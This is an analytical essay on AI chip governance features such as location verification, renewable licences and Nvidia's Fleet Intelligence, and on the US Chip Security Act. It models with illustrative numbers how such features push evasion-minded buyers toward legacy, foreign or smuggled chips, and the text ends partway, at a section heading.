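# How governance features on AI chips shift demand toward chips without them

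## Governance features and the supply of chips without them

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor built for training or running AI models. The American company Nvidia designs the best-known ones, including the A100, H100 and B300. The United States has restricted sales of such chips to China since 2022, but smugglers have taken them there anyway. Legislators and chipmakers have begun to look for controls that stay with the chip after it is sold. These controls, called governance features, report or limit where a chip runs, who runs it and for what purpose. They can be part of the chip's hardware, its firmware (the low-level software that starts and runs the hardware) or software that the owner must install.

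A governed chip is one with a working governance feature. All other chips are ungoverned, whatever their age or maker, and buyers who dislike the feature can look for those instead. Some will do so out of caution, while evasion-minded buyers will do so because they want to do something the feature would reveal or prevent. If the evasion-minded buyers are the ones who switch, the governed chips are left with people who would have followed the rules anyway. How much control governments lose this way depends on how many ungoverned chips exist and what they cost to buy and run. Nobody has measured the loss directly, because no governance feature on AI chips is yet both compulsory and widespread.

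### What the features do and what they cost

The feature closest to general use is location verification by signal delay, which the researcher Erich Grunewald explains in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. A "landmark" server at a known place sends a signal to the chip and times the reply, which the chip signs with its own cryptographic key to prove its identity. No signal travels faster than light, so if the reply takes *t* seconds, the chip can be at most *ct*/2 away, where *c* is the speed of light. A reply within about half a millisecond puts the chip inside 50 miles, which is roughly the precision that the Center for AI Safety Action Fund claims for the method in *The Chip Security Act*. Signals in glass fibre travel about a third slower than light in a vacuum, and routers add delay, so in practice the landmark has to be fairly close to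 the chip. A fast enough reply confirms that the chip is near the landmark, but a late or missing reply doesn't prove that it is elsewhere, because other things can delay or block a reply.

Location verification costs a rule-abiding owner almost nothing. Transformer cites estimates of under $1 million for the firmware update and of 100 to 500 landmark servers at about $25,000 each per year, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year worldwide. Spread over a million chips, the servers would cost at most $12.50 per chip a year. By comparison, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund estimates that smugglers took 140,000 chips to China in 2024, worth $5 billion to $7 billion, or about $36,000 to $50,000 each. Other drawbacks are harder to price. The chip needs an outside network connection, which some data centres prohibit for security, and owners may worry that the reporting channel could hide a back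 door. An owner who has moved the chip to a forbidden country also faces exposure, although the chip keeps running. That owner's expected loss is the damage from exposure, such as prosecution or a supplier refusing further sales, multiplied by the chance that somebody reads the report and acts on it.

A renewable licence works on the chip itself. The maker or a regulator issues a signed digital permit for a fixed period or a fixed amount of computation, and when the permit lapses the chip stops or slows down until a new one arrives. An owner who follows the rules faces paperwork and the risk that a lost connection, a bankrupt issuer or a change of government could shut down a working machine. An owner who has broken the rules loses the use of the chip when the current permit lapses. If the licence lasts 90 days and the chip has a useful life of four years, a smuggler who diverts the chip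 just after a renewal can sell only about one-sixteenth of that life. The licence is in effect a kill switch on a timer, and Transformer notes that Nvidia has publicly argued against kill switches in its processors.

Firmware can restrict a chip's use by slowing or blocking a particular kind of work, such as one type of calculation or links to more than a set number of other chips. Owners who never do that work lose little at first. They lose more if the firmware wrongly restricts lawful work, and when they resell the chip, because some second-hand buyers want unrestricted chips. Owners who want to do the restricted work lose its value, or pay someone to break the firmware if that is cheaper.

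The shift in demand depends on the burden, which is the money a given buyer expects to lose by owning a governed chip instead of an identical ungoverned one. A well-designed feature keeps the burden near zero for most buyers and makes it large for a few. Location checks place little burden on most buyers, but whether they place a large one on the few depends entirely on enforcement. Licences depend less on investigators, but they place more of the burden on honest buyers.

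### Controls on sale and controls inside the chip

Export controls apply to transactions. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put one such control into effect on 19 November 2026. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), exporters now need a licence, with some exceptions, to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil or the United Arab Emirates. They also need one to supply a data centre in any country if it provides more than a set amount of remote computing to companies headquartered in China.

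A smuggled H100 runs as well in Shanghai as in Texas. A buyer in Shanghai who pays above the normal price is paying for scarcity and the smuggler's risk, and would pay for both even if no chip had governance features. Most of the available price evidence concerns export controls of this kind. It can show how much buyers want a chip they cannot lawfully have, but it cannot by itself measure the ungoverned premium, which is the extra a buyer pays for a chip because it is ungoverned, after accounting for differences in performance and running cost.

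The two kinds of control depend on each other. A location check is useful only while some locations are off limits. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment told Transformer that the method makes sense only if the US government still cares about restricting China's access to chips. Location also reveals little about how a chip is used. A chip can be where its owner declared it, in Malaysia for example, while a Chinese firm rents it over the internet to train models. The remote-computing part of the November rule addresses this kind of use, which a delay measurement would not detect.

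### Where ungoverned chips come from

The first source is legacy stock, meaning chips made before the governance feature or the relevant sales restriction was introduced. How much stock counts as legacy depends on engineering as well as dates. According to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), Fleet Intelligence, the monitoring software that Nvidia now requires some customers to use, works on the Hopper generation (which includes the H100) and the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, but provides cryptographic proof of identity only on the newer two. The A100, from the generation before Hopper, is not listed as supported. Nvidia seems to have left Hopper out of the identity feature by choice rather than because of a hardware limit, since researchers have already demonstrated authenticated location checks on H100s. Later firmware could in principle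 add governance features to some legacy chips.

Makers outside the regime are the second source of chips without governance features, and Huawei is the obvious example. Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), an op-ed by a former congressman who opposes new chip mandates, puts Huawei's shipments within China at 572,000 accelerators in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier. These counts don't account for how powerful each chip is. Huawei also made these sales in a market where Nvidia's data-centre revenue is near zero, according to an August statement by Nvidia reported in The Standard. The growth shows that an alternative is available in large numbers, but it can hardly reflect a dislike of governance features on chips that buyers could not get.

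The third source is the grey market, the trade outside the maker's authorised channels, which includes chips diverted in breach of export controls. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) reports that Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, conceded to a Senate committee on 3 December that computers with Nvidia chips had been smuggled into China. In a separate case, American prosecutors allege that an intermediary bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025 and that some $510 million of equipment went to China within a few weeks, according to Exame's *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático* (2026). They also allege that the conspirators set out replica servers to fool inspectors. No court has yet tested these claims.

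A grey-market chip is ungoverned only if its governance feature is absent or inactive. At present, the operator has to install the reporting software, so a smuggler's customer can easily leave it out and still have a chip that does everything a lawfully sold one does.

An always-on feature that the owner could not remove at a tolerable cost would change this. If the feature were a renewable licence, a diverted chip would stop working within months. If it were a location check, the chip would keep working, but when it failed to confirm its position, investigators could trace it to the last lawful owner. The intermediary would bear that risk, and would raise his price or leave the trade. In both cases, newly diverted chips would become poor substitutes for chips without the feature, and their former buyers would turn to legacy stock and foreign makers. The regulator gains only to the extent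 that those two sources cannot meet the extra demand. Legacy stock wears out and cannot be replenished, but foreign output can grow, so the feature may restrain evasion-minded buyers for some years and then become ineffective.

### The Chip Security Act in December 2026

The main attempt to make governance features compulsory is the Chip Security Act, which members of both houses of Congress introduced in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 on 26 March 2026 (The Ripon Advance, *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act*). Its sponsors have since tried to pass it as part of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence bill, and the Senate's version included it by 11 November (The Korea Times, *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*, 2026). On 3 December, Tim Scott, the chairman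 of the Senate Banking Committee, backed the chip measures for the first time (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). The Act was then a strong candidate to become law, but Congress was still considering the chip measures (Marketplace, *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales*, 2026).

The 2025 version of the Chip Security Act gave the Commerce Department 180 days to impose the basic requirement, and the committee's text gave it a year (Rehman 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*). Huizenga (2026), *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, which the Act's House sponsor offered for the defence bill in June, keeps the one-year deadline. It would direct the Secretary of Commerce to require a "chip security mechanism" on every covered chip that is exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. The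 mechanism must allow reliable verification of whether the chip has gone to a forbidden destination. Delay-based location checks, periodic on-site audits and attestations by an American company that keeps the chips under its own control all qualify. The Secretary may vary the requirement by region and by party, and the section does not direct the Secretary to require hardware changes.

As drafted, the requirement applies when a chip is transferred, regardless of when it was made. An old A100 that one Malaysian firm sells to another after the deadline would need a mechanism, while an identical one that stays with its owner would not. Chips inside the United States are exempt, as are chips that their makers neither design nor market for data centres, such as gaming cards. Audits are the weakest of the permitted options. Rehman objects that "periodic" inspections need not be random, which gives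 an owner time to rearrange the racks, and the alleged use of replica servers suggests that smugglers have also thought of this. A replica would fail a signed check because it holds no genuine key.

The drafters also foresaw the shift toward foreign chips. Huizenga's amendment would have the Secretary assess every year how competitive foreign accelerators are. It would also allow a waiver of the requirements if they unduly burden American competitiveness and conflict with national security, and if other export-control powers have failed to deal with a sufficient volume of foreign chips that the requirements don't cover. Congress would get 30 days' notice and a quantitative justification.

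The clause that supporters cite on kill switches is a rule of construction, under which nothing in the section "may be construed to direct the Secretary to" require a mechanism that may hinder a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism" (a geofence stops a chip from working outside a set area). The Center for AI Safety Action Fund overstates the clause when it concludes that the Act "explicitly forbids" these things. The clause removes any duty to require a kill switch but does not prohibit one, and a neighbouring line preserves the Secretary's other enforcement authority. Opponents have overstated in the other direction, at least about the June text. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* warns that Commerce would have to assess workload checks and kill switches. The June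 version does not list either for assessment, though it allows for any method that the Secretary thinks appropriate against unauthorised use.

There is also disagreement about whether the technology is ready. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says that people at Nvidia told him privately they could do it. They put nothing in writing, and the company did not confirm his account. But Nvidia's conduct since then makes it hard to argue that tracking is flatly infeasible.

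### Fleet Intelligence

In December 2025, Nvidia revealed optional software for managing data centres, later named Fleet Intelligence. NVIDIA (2026) announced its general availability the following May. The operator installs a small open-source program on each server, which sends data on temperature, power, faults and configuration to a cloud service that Nvidia manages. The operator can see the whole fleet on one dashboard, including where the processors are. The software cannot disable a chip or alter its behaviour. Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, judged at the software's release that it would do little against smuggling because operators could choose not to use it.

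The option has since narrowed. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, citing Bloomberg, reported that early in November 2026 Nvidia made enrolment a condition of official partner status for Southeast Asian cloud companies. Partners get preferred access to scarce chips. On 30 November Nvidia announced a requirement for "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI computing) outside the United States, which CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* describes as covering some of them. The stated purpose is to let these customers verify the identity and location of their chips in BIS audits. Nvidia says it will also inspect sites after delivery.

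Nvidia says the software covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs (graphics processing units; most AI chips are GPUs). That is fewer than the estimated 140,000 chips smuggled to China in 2024 alone. Nvidia had not said when the requirement begins, which generations of chip it applies to or what happens to a provider that refuses, according to Infobae's *Nvidia exigirá a las nubes de IA fuera de Estados Unidos verificar* (2026).

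A more basic limit is that the software gives Nvidia no data directly and "cannot unilaterally identify smuggled inventory", according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nvidia tightens chip tracking ahead of Huang's congressional appearance*. This seems to conflict with the service running on Nvidia's own cloud. The two accounts are compatible if Nvidia hosts the data without looking at it until the customer shares it, and Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia does not automatically receive every customer's location data. The tool can help auditors count chips. If a provider bought 10,000 chips and can show an auditor only 8,000, somebody has to explain the missing 2,000, but the tool won't show where they are if they are running in another country without the software.

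For now, whether a chip is governed depends more on contracts than on hardware. A Blackwell chip sold to a neocloud in Malaysia that must install the software becomes a governed chip, while an identical chip sold to a buyer without that obligation does not.

### Which evidence answers which question

Because direct experience is so limited, each part of the problem needs evidence from a different source. Graphics cards that Nvidia sold with and without a limit on cryptocurrency mining offer the best comparison for estimating what buyers pay to avoid a firmware restriction. Accelerator prices in China can show how much buyers shut out of lawful trade will pay and how readily they substitute older chips, but a price raised by scarcity should not be mistaken for a premium on ungoverned chips. Cars and phones that had security devices only in new models provide evidence on displacement, the part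 of an unwanted activity that moves to unprotected units instead of stopping. Goods that stayed legal after a ban because they already existed can show whether people stockpile before a deadline and how the price of a fixed stock changes afterwards. Foreign chipmakers' sales show how much capacity lies outside the regime, but rarely why customers chose it.

The neocloud requirement could eventually provide a direct test. If providers subject to it began to pay more for A100s than the chips' performance warrants, or switched orders from Nvidia to Huawei, demand for AI chips would be shifting in response to a real governance feature.

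## How a buyer chooses and how the ungoverned premium forms

Whether a cloud company has overpaid for an A100 depends on what it could have bought instead. In the simplest case, a buyer with room for one chip can install a governed one, install an ungoverned one or leave the slot empty.

The governed chip costs *P*. Over its life it earns *V* after ordinary running costs and imposes the burden *g*, so buying it leaves the buyer with *V* − *P* − *g*. The ungoverned chip is older or comes from a weaker maker, so it earns only a fraction *q* of *V*. It also adds a running cost *c* for extra electricity, the missing warranty and the risk of fraud. At a price of *p*, it leaves the buyer with *qV* − *c* − *p*. A buyer who leaves the slot empty gets zero.

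### The most a buyer will pay

The ungoverned chip is better than an empty slot if *p* is below *qV* − *c*. It is better than the governed chip if *qV* − *c* − *p* is greater than *V* − *P* − *g*, which means that *p* must be below *P* + *g* − (1 − *q*)*V* − *c*. Both conditions have to hold, so the most the buyer will pay is

the smaller of *qV* − *c* and *P* + *g* − (1 − *q*)*V* − *c*.

The longer expression starts with the governed chip's price and burden, which the buyer avoids by turning it down. It then subtracts the value of the work that the slower chip won't do and the extra cost of running that chip.

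Suppose that *V* = 50, *P* = 30 and *c* = 4, in thousands of dollars, and *q* = 0.5. These figures are illustrative, not estimates. The shorter expression then equals 21 and the longer one equals 1 + *g*. A buyer with no burden will pay up to 1 for the slower chip, because the governed chip is already a good purchase. A privacy-minded buyer with a burden of 10 will pay up to 11. An evader who finds the governed chip useless has a burden of at least 50, the chip's whole value, so the longer expression gives at least 51. But the slower chip is worth only 21 to the evader after running costs, so the evader will pay no more than 21.

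Once the burden reaches *V* − *P*, here 20, the governed chip is no longer worth buying, so a larger burden doesn't raise the ceiling further. A smuggler who risks prison therefore has the same ceiling, 21, as a firm that would lose only a little money on a governed chip. This means the prices evaders pay give only a lower bound on their burden. If the maker cuts the governed chip's price by 5, the privacy-minded buyer's ceiling falls from 11 to 6, while the evader's stays at 21.

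### What makes up the burden

The burden has several parts:

*g* = *dF* + *L* + *R*.

Here *d* is the extra chance of detection that the feature creates, *F* is the penalty in money, *L* is the value of lost functions, and *R* is the harm to privacy and reliability.

Only the extra chance of detection counts toward *dF*, because investigators sometimes catch people who use ungoverned chips too, though how often is uncertain. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, assumes that about 25% of the computing power diverted to China had been detected, with a range of 10% to 80%. It bases the 25% figure partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. If a location check raised the chance of detection from 25% to 65%, and detection cost the owner $50,000 per chip, *dF* would be $20,000. In the example, that is just enough to make the governed chip not worth buying.

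The penalty depends on who owns the chip and where they are. Avellar and Grunewald (2026) explain in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that BIS can impose civil penalties on foreign companies on its own, while criminal cases go through the Justice Department and involve indictment and extradition. Epoch AI points out that selling US-restricted chips is not illegal inside China. A data centre in Shenzhen may therefore lose little if a location check exposes it, provided the chip keeps running. The intermediary's charge for his own risk is part of the diverted chip's price, so adding it to the data centre's penalty would count it twice.

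How much a buyer loses when a governance feature restricts a chip's functions depends on the buyer's work. A cap on high-speed links between chips, which the think tank CNAS describes in *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), would hurt a company that trains large models but not one that runs small models on separate servers. The loss is easiest to price when the blocked work has a market value. With a limit on cryptocurrency mining, for example, the loss is the mining revenue the owner gives up.

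Privacy costs depend on design and trust. CNAS contrasts the Clipper chip, a National Security Agency device with a built-in back door for officials, with the Secure Enclave in Apple's phones and laptops, which protects the customer's data and helps deter theft. Some buyers would pay extra for a feature like the Secure Enclave, so their burden would be negative. With a burden of −2, the ceiling in the example falls to −1, so the buyer wouldn't take the legacy chip even for free.

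Other ways of checking location burden the owner more than a signal test does. Avellar and Grunewald classify delay-based checks as non-invasive and on-site inspections as invasive. They also discuss random return requests, which give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send a particular chip to an American embassy or similar office. They expect the burden to be small because data centres already replace failed chips and BIS could lend a replacement. That seems right on average, since an inspector would recall few chips, but a company in the middle of a long training run may mind more if an inspector chooses which chip it must unplug.

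A buyer can also try to defeat the feature. Avellar and Grunewald describe how owners could disguise a chip's position by sending its signals along a roundabout route or over unusually fast private links, and how attackers could take over a landmark server. The burden can't exceed the cost of the cheapest reliable way round the feature. If a buyer could defeat it for 8 per chip, the burden would be 8 and the ceiling for a legacy chip would fall from 21 to 9. This fits their argument that an imperfect check is still useful if it makes evasion more expensive. The limit on the burden also means that buyers will pay little to avoid a feature they can easily break, so a small premium doesn't prove that the feature is harmless.

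### What the ungoverned chip gives up

The value of *q* depends on the chip's age and the buyer's work. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) covers chips released from the mid-2000s to 2025. Their speed at 16-bit arithmetic, a format common in AI work, doubled every 1.43 years. Memory size and bandwidth, the rate at which data moves between memory and processor, took about 3.3 to 3.4 years to double. If those trends continue, a four-year-old chip will have about 14% of a new chip's calculating speed but a little over 40% of its memory bandwidth, so buyers whose work is limited by memory will give up much less by using old chips.

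Export policy can also change *q*, because looser limits on lawful sales can give evaders a better ungoverned alternative. Del Sozzo and colleagues estimate that proposed changes to American rules could narrow the performance gap between controlled and uncontrolled chips from 23.6 times to 3.54 times. An uncontrolled chip would then offer about 28% of the performance of a controlled one, up from about 4%. If value follows performance, the most an evader in the example would pay for an uncontrolled chip rises from below zero to about 10.

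Electricity is a large part of the running cost. Chips' power consumption doubled only about every 15 years, so almost all of their gain in speed was also a gain in efficiency. On these trends, a four-year-old chip uses nearly six times as much electricity as a new one for the same calculation. The missing warranty may cost the buyer little. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 A100 and H100 chips at an American supercomputing centre, which replaced about 0.45% of them a year. At that rate, the expected loss on a $30,000 chip is about $540 over four years. Chips that a smuggler has packed and moved twice may fail more often.

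The risk of fraud is harder to price. The National Research Council's *Understanding the Demand for Illegal Drugs* (2010) notes that illegal markets usually lack quality certification and legal protection against cheating. A grey-market chip buyer has the same problem, and the replica servers in the alleged smuggling scheme show how convincing a fake can look. A buyer who pays 21 for a dead chip also loses more than one who pays 11, so treating *c* as a fixed number is a simplification.

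### From one buyer to a market price

Suppose that 60 evaders and 80 privacy-minded buyers each want one chip, alongside many buyers with no burden. Owners hold 100 legacy chips and will sell them for whatever they can get. The evaders outbid everyone else and take 60. The 80 privacy-minded buyers compete for the remaining 40 and bid the price up to 11, the most they will pay. The evaders also pay 11, although they would have paid 21. The 40 privacy-minded buyers who miss out buy governed chips, which are as good a deal for them as legacy chips at 11.

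With only 50 legacy chips, the evaders bid against each other and the price rises to 21. Ten evaders get no chip, and all 80 privacy-minded buyers choose governed chips. The least eager buyer who still gets a chip sets the price, so a small change in the stock can move the price sharply. In the example, the price falls from 21 to 11 when the stock rises from 59 chips to 61. Real buyers have many different burdens, so a real price would change more smoothly.

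The ungoverned premium is the legacy chip's price minus what a buyer with no burden would pay for its performance alone. That buyer would pay 1, so the premium is 10 with a stock of 100 and 20 with a stock of 50. Legacy chips would also have sold for 1 if no chip had the feature, so their owners gain the premium without doing anything.

That baseline of 1 assumes that the buyer has room for only one chip. A buyer with spare space and power could replace one governed chip with two legacy chips, each half as fast. At 11 each, plus 4 each in extra running costs, the pair costs 30, the same as the governed chip, so for this buyer a price of 11 includes no premium.

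Drug researchers make a similar adjustment when they compare prices by purity. *How Drug Enforcement Affects Drug Prices* (Caulkins and Reuter, 2010) counts a $100 gram of powder that is half cocaine as $200 per pure gram. Dividing a chip's price by its speed is reasonable if buyers can easily use more of the slower chips. It understates the premium if they are short of space or electricity, or if their work runs badly when spread over many weak chips. An analyst who doesn't know which limit the buyers face could put the premium at 10 or at zero from the same sale.

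### When supply responds

A fixed stock is a reasonable assumption for the first months after a rule, but a high price later attracts new supply. If the legacy stock is 50 and a foreign maker can supply any number of equivalent half-speed chips for 15 each, the price falls from 21 to 15. The maker sells 10 chips to the evaders who had gone without, and the privacy-minded buyers still choose governed chips. At a price of 8, everyone with a burden would switch. The table compares the four cases, with money in thousands of dollars.

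| Legacy stock | New supply | Price | Evaders supplied | Privacy-minded buyers who switch | Total spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | None | 11 | 60 | 40 | 1,100 |
| 50 | None | 21 | 50 | 0 | 1,050 |
| 50 | Unlimited at 15 | 15 | 60 | 0 | 900 |
| 50 | Unlimited at 8 | 8 | 60 | 80 | 1,120 |

The price is highest in the only case where some evaders go without a chip, and lowest in the case where the regulator loses track of the most buyers. Buyers purchase 50 ungoverned chips in the first case and 140 in the second, but spend nearly the same total on them.

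Leakage from lawful trade is another source of new supply, and its price includes the cost of getting caught. Becker, Murphy and Grossman (2006), in *The Market for Illegal Goods*, work out what competing smugglers have to charge to break even. Adapted to chips, the formula is

price = (*k* + *A*)(1 + *θ*) + *θS*.

Here *k* is the lawful cost of the chip, *A* is what the smuggler spends to avoid detection and *S* is the punishment per chip caught. The odds of capture, *θ*, are the chance of capture divided by the chance of getting through. They appear in the formula because the smuggler's income from successful deliveries has to cover the losses on failed ones. In Caulkins and Reuter's example, traffickers who lose a third of their drugs to seizures must ship 1.5 kilograms for every kilogram that users consume.

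If *k* = 30, *A* = 2, *S* = 8 and the authorities catch one chip in five, *θ* is 0.25 and the smuggler has to charge 42. Suppose that the diverted chip is a current model with its governance feature missing or inactive, and that it has the same extra running cost of 4. It is then worth 46 to an evader, who gains 4 by buying it at 42. The evader will now pay no more than 17 for a legacy chip, because above that price the diverted chip is the better purchase. If the authorities start catching one chip in three, the smuggler has to charge 52 and finds no customers. Enforcement has then removed a competing source of supply, so the premium rises. With a legacy stock of 50, the legacy price goes from 17 to 21 and ten evaders go without.

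Some forms of avoidance cost smugglers very little. CNAS estimates that a shell company costs a few thousand dollars and takes hours or days to set up, while investigators can take years to expose it. In one case it describes, a smuggler used a Malaysian shell company to buy 2,400 chips and installed them in a local data centre to fool inspectors before shipping them to China. If the shell company cost $5,000 to set up, it would have added about $2 to the cost of each chip, though staging the installation probably cost far more.

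The formula also assumes that the authorities seize what they detect. Epoch AI stresses that detecting diversion is easier than intercepting it, since catching a repeat offender can expose shipments that have already arrived. If the authorities punish one smuggler in five but recover no chips, the price in the example is only 33.6. Using a detection rate as the seizure rate would overstate the cost of smuggling.

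Legacy chips become less attractive over time mainly because new chips improve. At the supercomputing centre's replacement rate, a stock of 100 chips would lose fewer than two in four years. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) treats sales of AI chips as a short-lived risk because the chips typically last only a few years, while a chip factory can supply new ones for many years. Verified decommissioning would remove old chips from the stock sooner. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) includes it among the tasks of securing computing power.

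To see how obsolescence affects each group, suppose the newest governed chip always costs 30 and yields 50, and the legacy chip starts at half its speed. If *q* then halves every 1.43 years, the privacy-minded buyer's ceiling reaches zero after about 14 months and the evader's after a little under four years. If the work depends on memory bandwidth, the ceilings take nearly three years and about nine years to reach zero. If demand for computing instead grows so quickly that each calculation keeps its value, the legacy chip remains worth 21 to the evader, while the privacy-minded buyer gives up more and more by not buying the newest chip. Under either assumption, privacy-minded buyers return to governed chips first. A foreign maker that improves its chips as quickly as Nvidia would prevent that return, because its newest chips would not fall further behind.

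### What an observed premium shows

A premium can rise because demand grows, either because the feature becomes more burdensome or because more people want to do what it prevents. With 100 legacy chips, an increase from 60 evaders to 120 raises the price from 11 to 21 while sales stay at 100. This leaves 20 evaders without chips that a more flexible supply could have provided, but someone who looked only at sales might conclude that the control had done nothing. The National Research Council describes the same pattern in drug markets, where enforcement restricts supply while demand grows, so consumption barely changes when it would otherwise have risen.

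A premium can also rise because supply shrinks, as when the legacy stock fell from 100 to 50. How far it rises depends on the buyers. If they have no good alternative, the price rises steeply and they buy nearly as much as before. If they readily give up or switch to governed chips, a small price rise cuts sales sharply. The National Research Council therefore warns against treating the price as the policy's goal. A control that drives most buyers back to governed chips might leave only a modest premium.

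Sellers may also be charging for legal risk. Caulkins and Reuter estimate that in 1990 compensation for the risk of prison made up 24% of the retail price of cocaine, and compensation for physical danger another 33%. Growing and refining the drug accounted for about 1%. The lawful price is a much larger share of what a buyer pays for a diverted chip. Epoch AI suggests that these chips may resell for 1.5 to 2 times the maker's price, which would make that share half to two-thirds. The rest reflects legal risk, avoidance, the smuggler's ordinary costs and scarcity, all of which can raise the price even when no chip has governance features.

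More enforcement doesn't always raise prices. Caulkins and Reuter think it plausible that an American cocaine seller in 2005 was more than five times as likely to go to prison as one in 1985, yet the price was only 25% as high. They suggest that drug markets can stay out of equilibrium for long periods, and that growth may have lowered distribution costs. Pollack and Reuter (2014), in *Does tougher enforcement make drugs more expensive?*, find that prohibition itself raises prices far above those of a legal market, but find little evidence that increasing the risks for sellers raises them further. Enforcement could be more effective for AI chips than for drugs, because few companies can make the chips and each chip can be individually identified. Even so, the drug evidence is a reason not to use the premium to measure enforcement effort.

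The price of ungoverned chips may jump immediately after a new rule because suppliers have had no time to respond, or earlier if buyers stock up in advance. Some buyers may find no chips at any price. The few sales that take place would then be a poor guide to the premium a year later.

### Price, quantity and spending

Caulkins and Reuter (1996), in *The Meaning and Utility of Drug Prices*, complain that people often say "demand" when they mean consumption. Demand has shifted toward ungoverned AI chips if buyers want more of them at the same price, with everything else unchanged. If a foreign maker of these chips cuts its price and sells more, consumption has risen but demand may not have changed, so sales figures alone can't show whether demand has shifted.

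Epoch AI estimates that about 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million (an H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100). Its two main methods don't rely on prices. One starts from known cases of diversion and adjusts for undetected ones, and the other multiplies the number of Chinese sellers by how many chips each handles. The yearly figure tripled from about 159,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 to 480,000 in 2025. The number of chips rose less, from 169,000 to 280,000, because the later ones were more powerful. Epoch AI attributes part of the growth to tighter export controls, which gave buyers more reason to use smugglers. In April 2025, the US had restricted the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. Removing a lawful option can therefore increase the number of illicit sales even if it reduces the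 total computing power that buyers obtain.

Total spending matters because it is income for the sellers. Becker and colleagues show that, in a competitive market, the percentage change in spending is approximately (1 + *ε*) times the percentage change in the cost of supply. The elasticity *ε* is the percentage change in quantity when the price rises by 1%. For drugs they put it at about −0.5, so a 10% rise in cost reduces consumption by about 5% and increases spending by about 5%. With an elasticity of −1.5, spending would fall by about 5%. For chips, it also matters who receives the money, because a foreign chipmaker can spend it on a better product and so raise *q* for later buyers, while the owner of an old A100 just gets a windfall.

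Separating the causes of a premium takes several kinds of data, not just price. The table lists the effect each cause would have on its own and the records that would help identify it.

| Cause | Price of ungoverned chips | Quantity sold | Records needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The feature becomes more burdensome, or more buyers dislike it | Rises | Rises if supply can respond | Orders before and after the change, by type of buyer; cost of defeating the feature |
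| Supply shrinks | Rises | Falls | Legacy stock, retirements, seizures and foreign output |
| Sellers face more legal risk | Rises, most directly for diverted chips | Diverted sales fall | Prices of the same model in lawful and illicit sales; prosecutions and penalties |
| Governed chips become dearer or harder to get | Rises | Rises if supply can respond | Governed prices and waiting times |
| All computing becomes more valuable | Rises, along with the price of governed chips | Rises if supply can respond | Rental prices for computing on both kinds of chip |

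Ideally, each sale record would include the date, model, condition, location, warranty, number of chips, price paid and whether a governance feature was working. Procurement contracts can supply some of these details. C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) draws on Chinese procurement contracts from July 2025 to January 2026, including purchases by universities and research institutions. Such contracts are better evidence than a dealer's asking price, but private companies and secretive buyers are less likely to publish them.

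Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence requirement will be awkward to study with second-hand prices. It applies to the cloud company, not the chip, so two identical used Blackwell chips should sell for the same price even if only one came from a company that had to run the software. Any burden is more likely to show up in these companies' chip orders, or in what customers will pay to rent from them.

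## How buyers sort themselves and what the sorting reveals

If one cloud company orders governed chips without complaint and another pays extra to avoid them, the two probably differ in some way that outsiders can't see. Economists call sorting by hidden information adverse selection. With AI chips, it means that buyers with the most to hide tend to choose ungoverned chips. The theory comes from three 1970s papers on used cars, job applicants and insurance, none of which fits the chip market exactly.

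### Used cars and medical insurance

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) begins with used cars, whose condition only their owners know. In its example, quality *x* is spread evenly from 0 to 2, and a car is worth *x* to its owner and 1.5*x* to a buyer. At a price *p*, only owners of cars with quality below *p* will sell. The average quality on offer is then *p*/2, so the average car is worth 0.75*p* to a buyer. That is less than the price, so nobody buys, even though every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner.

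Buyers in the grey market for chips risk getting fakes. Akerlof expects merchants who can identify and guarantee quality to profit in such markets, so a smuggler known for delivering working chips can probably charge more.

Governance features create a different problem because the buyer has the hidden information. Akerlof's discussion of medical insurance is a closer parallel. He explains that Americans over 65 had difficulty buying insurance because each rise in the premium drove away healthier applicants. Those who remained were sicker on average, so the insurer had to raise the premium again and might eventually sell no policies.

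Ungoverned chips go through only the first half of this process. In the previous section's example, 100 legacy chips sold for $11,000 each to 60 evaders and 40 privacy-minded buyers. With only 50 chips, the price rose to $21,000 and every buyer was an evader. The higher price left a worse group of buyers, as in insurance, but the worse group did not push the price up again. An insurer pays for its customers' illnesses, whereas the owner of an old A100 gets the same money from an evader as from a hospital. The seller can't see what the buyer intends to do with the chip, but any harm falls mainly on third parties. The market therefore doesn't collapse, and the seller has little reason to ask about the buyer's plans unless the law creates one.

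### A governed chip as a signal

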